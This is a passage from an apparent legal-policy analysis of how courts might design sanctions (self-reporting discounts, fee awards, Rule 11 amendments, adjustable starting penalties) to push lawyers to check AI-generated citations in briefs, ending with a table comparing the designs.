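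The article also claims that a hallucinated citation could never pass, because the case would have no text. *Mata* suggests otherwise, since the lawyers there submitted copies of opinions that ChatGPT had written. The system would have to compare each copy with a trusted database, and a court with such a database could look up the citations without asking for copies.

A lawyer can download 20 cases without reading any of them, so for subtle errors the main benefit would go to people who read the brief later. An opponent or clerk could open any cited case immediately, without a paid subscription, which would make random audits cheaper.

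### Lower penalties for self-correction

Prompt correction can limit the harm from an error, so a court has reason to encourage it. Kaplow and Shavell's 1994 article, *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how an enforcer can encourage offenders to come forward without weakening deterrence. Suppose an offender has a 10% chance of paying a $4,000 fine. If the enforcer charges slightly less than $400 to those who report themselves, offenders will do so. Breaking the rule still costs them about $400 on average, so they have almost the same reason to obey it. The enforcer no longer has to investigate those who report, and people who dislike risk are better off with a small certain payment than a small chance of a large one.

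The right discount for self-reporting depends on how easily the court would have found the error. In the earlier example, the expected fine at Oregon's rates was $400 for a fabricated citation and $100 for a misrepresented authority. If the court halved the $500 and $1,000 rates for lawyers who report themselves, a lawyer who discovered both errors after filing would save money by reporting the fabricated citation for $250. Reporting the misrepresented authority would cost $500, five times the expected fine for staying silent. A uniform discount would therefore encourage lawyers to report the errors that the court was likely to find anyway.

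Many lawyers would correct both errors regardless, because their professional rules require it. Others would hesitate even with a large discount, because they could lose a client by admitting an error.

Kaplow and Shavell also assume that offenders know what they have done. A lawyer whose filing misrepresents a case usually doesn't know it, so a discount for self-reporting helps only if the lawyer keeps checking after filing. The discount has to end once someone else finds the error. Otherwise a lawyer can wait for the opponent to complain, as with Rule 11's grace period.

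The court should also make the discount conditional on a full correction, unlike those in *Leiske* and *Williams*. Lawyers would have to reread every cited case before claiming the lower penalty, and they would lose it if the corrected brief still misstated one. The discount would then reward more than deleting the visible errors.

### Paying whoever finds the errors

The fee award in *Williams* and the refusal of fees in *Noland* both give opponents a reason to search briefs for errors and report them.

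Fee awards do less to encourage the search for subtle errors, because an opponent recovers fees only when the search succeeds. Suppose looking up all the citations in a brief costs the opponent $75 and reading all the cases costs $1,500, and each search has a one-in-five chance of finding something the judge will sanction. The opponent would recover an average of $15 for the lookups and $300 for the reading, for average losses of $60 and $1,200. To cover the cost of reading, the court would have to award $7,500 for each success.

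That calculation leaves out the opponent's best reason to read the cases, which is to win. Exposing a misrepresented case can defeat an argument, so a competent opponent will read the important cases regardless of fees. The fees mainly affect whether the opponent also checks the minor citations, and whether they tell the court about an error or only answer the argument.

Larger rewards would also encourage weak accusations. An opponent could call every debatable reading a misrepresentation and force the other side to defend itself. Rule 11 discourages this somewhat by letting a judge make the losing side pay for a failed sanctions motion. Rewards also do nothing when nobody is well placed to search for errors, such as when the opponent has no lawyer.

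### Rodriguez's changes to Rule 11

Rodriguez proposes four amendments to make Rule 11 deter AI errors better. The rule would:

1. spell out what a reasonable inquiry into AI output requires;
2. drop the bad-faith test that some courts apply when a judge raises the problem;
3. end the grace period for AI hallucinations;
4. give judges more freedom to compensate parties for the harm.

The first could do the most to encourage checking for subtle errors, if a reasonable inquiry included reading each case to confirm that it supports the point it is cited for. A rule that required only that citations exist would encourage lawyers to just look them up. The second would let judges in the Second Circuit punish a lawyer who checked carelessly but honestly.

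The fourth would make opponents who find errors more likely to recover their costs. Under the present rule, a judge can order a lawyer to pay the opponent's fees only if the opponent has asked for sanctions, and in AI cases the judge usually acts first.

Ending the grace period is harder to justify. It would stop lawyers from waiting to be caught, but it would also remove their main incentive under the rule to withdraw a bad brief quickly. A reduced penalty would preserve some of that incentive. The change would also require a definition of a hallucination. Rodriguez's signs of a hallucination include real cases that do not support the brief's claims. Under that definition, an opponent could demand immediate sanctions over an ordinary disagreement about what a case means. The objection that the 1983 version of Rule 11 discouraged new legal theories would apply here too.

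Some scholars doubt that changing sanctions is enough. Rodriguez cites Jessica Gunder, who considers Rule 11 a poor fit for AI errors partly because it does not cover discovery disputes. Raymond Brescia favours adding rules that apply before filing, such as requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI. A judge could use these disclosures to decide which briefs to read more closely, but that gives lawyers who used AI a reason not to disclose it.

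### A starting sum that judges can adjust

A court can combine a penalty schedule with discretion by publishing a starting sum for each type of error and letting the judge adjust the total with written reasons. Federal judges sentence criminals similarly, starting with a calculated range and explaining any departure. The Oregon court did something close to this in *Doiban*.

Suppose the starting penalties are $500 for a fabricated citation and $4,000 for a misrepresented authority. The penalty for a brief with two fabricated citations and one misrepresented authority would start at $5,000. If the lawyer reported all three errors before anyone noticed, the judge might lower it to $1,000. If the misrepresented case was central to the argument and the lawyer defended it after a warning, the judge might raise it to $10,000. Lawyers would know roughly what an error costs, and appeals courts could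 see whether judges treated similar cases alike.

Writing the reasons takes time, and penalties become much less predictable if judges adjust nearly every total. The starting sums could also influence judges too strongly, as the $3,000 minimum may have influenced California's water boards.

The greater danger for subtle errors is that the judge counts a sizeable number of fake cases and stops without checking how the real ones are described. This is roughly what happened in *Doiban*. To prevent it, a court could have a clerk read two randomly chosen cases from the brief before the judge sets the penalty, and require the judge to state how many of the cited cases anyone had read. These steps would improve the error count in briefs already under suspicion. To find misrepresented authority in briefs that look clean, the court would also have to audit some filings that nobody had complained about.

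| Design | Effect on checking for subtle errors | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deep audits | Strong, because any cited source may be read in full | Clerks' reading time | Fines become very large at low audit rates, and the incentive weakens as AI improves |
| Sentinel tasks | Strong, if the planted errors require reading | Bonuses, and time spent making and checking planted errors | Reviewers may recognize them, and they are unsafe in court filings |
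| Certificates of reading or verification | Moderate, if they cover what the source says | Lawyers' time | Courts can rarely tell whether a certificate is true |
| Filing copies of cases | Weak for the lawyer, but makes later checks cheaper | Changes to filing systems | Lawyers can attach cases without reading them |
| Discounts for self-correction | Moderate, if the discount is larger for errors that are harder to detect | Lower fines, and time to check corrections | Lawyers cannot report errors they have not noticed |
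| Fees for finders | Moderate, mostly for minor citations | More disputes over sanctions | Unsuccessful searches go unpaid |
| Rodriguez's amendments | Depends on how the rule defines a reasonable inquiry | Less freedom to make new arguments | Ending the grace period discourages quick withdrawal |
| Adjustable starting sums | Strong only if someone reads the sources | Judges' time to give reasons | Judges may count only the obvious errors |
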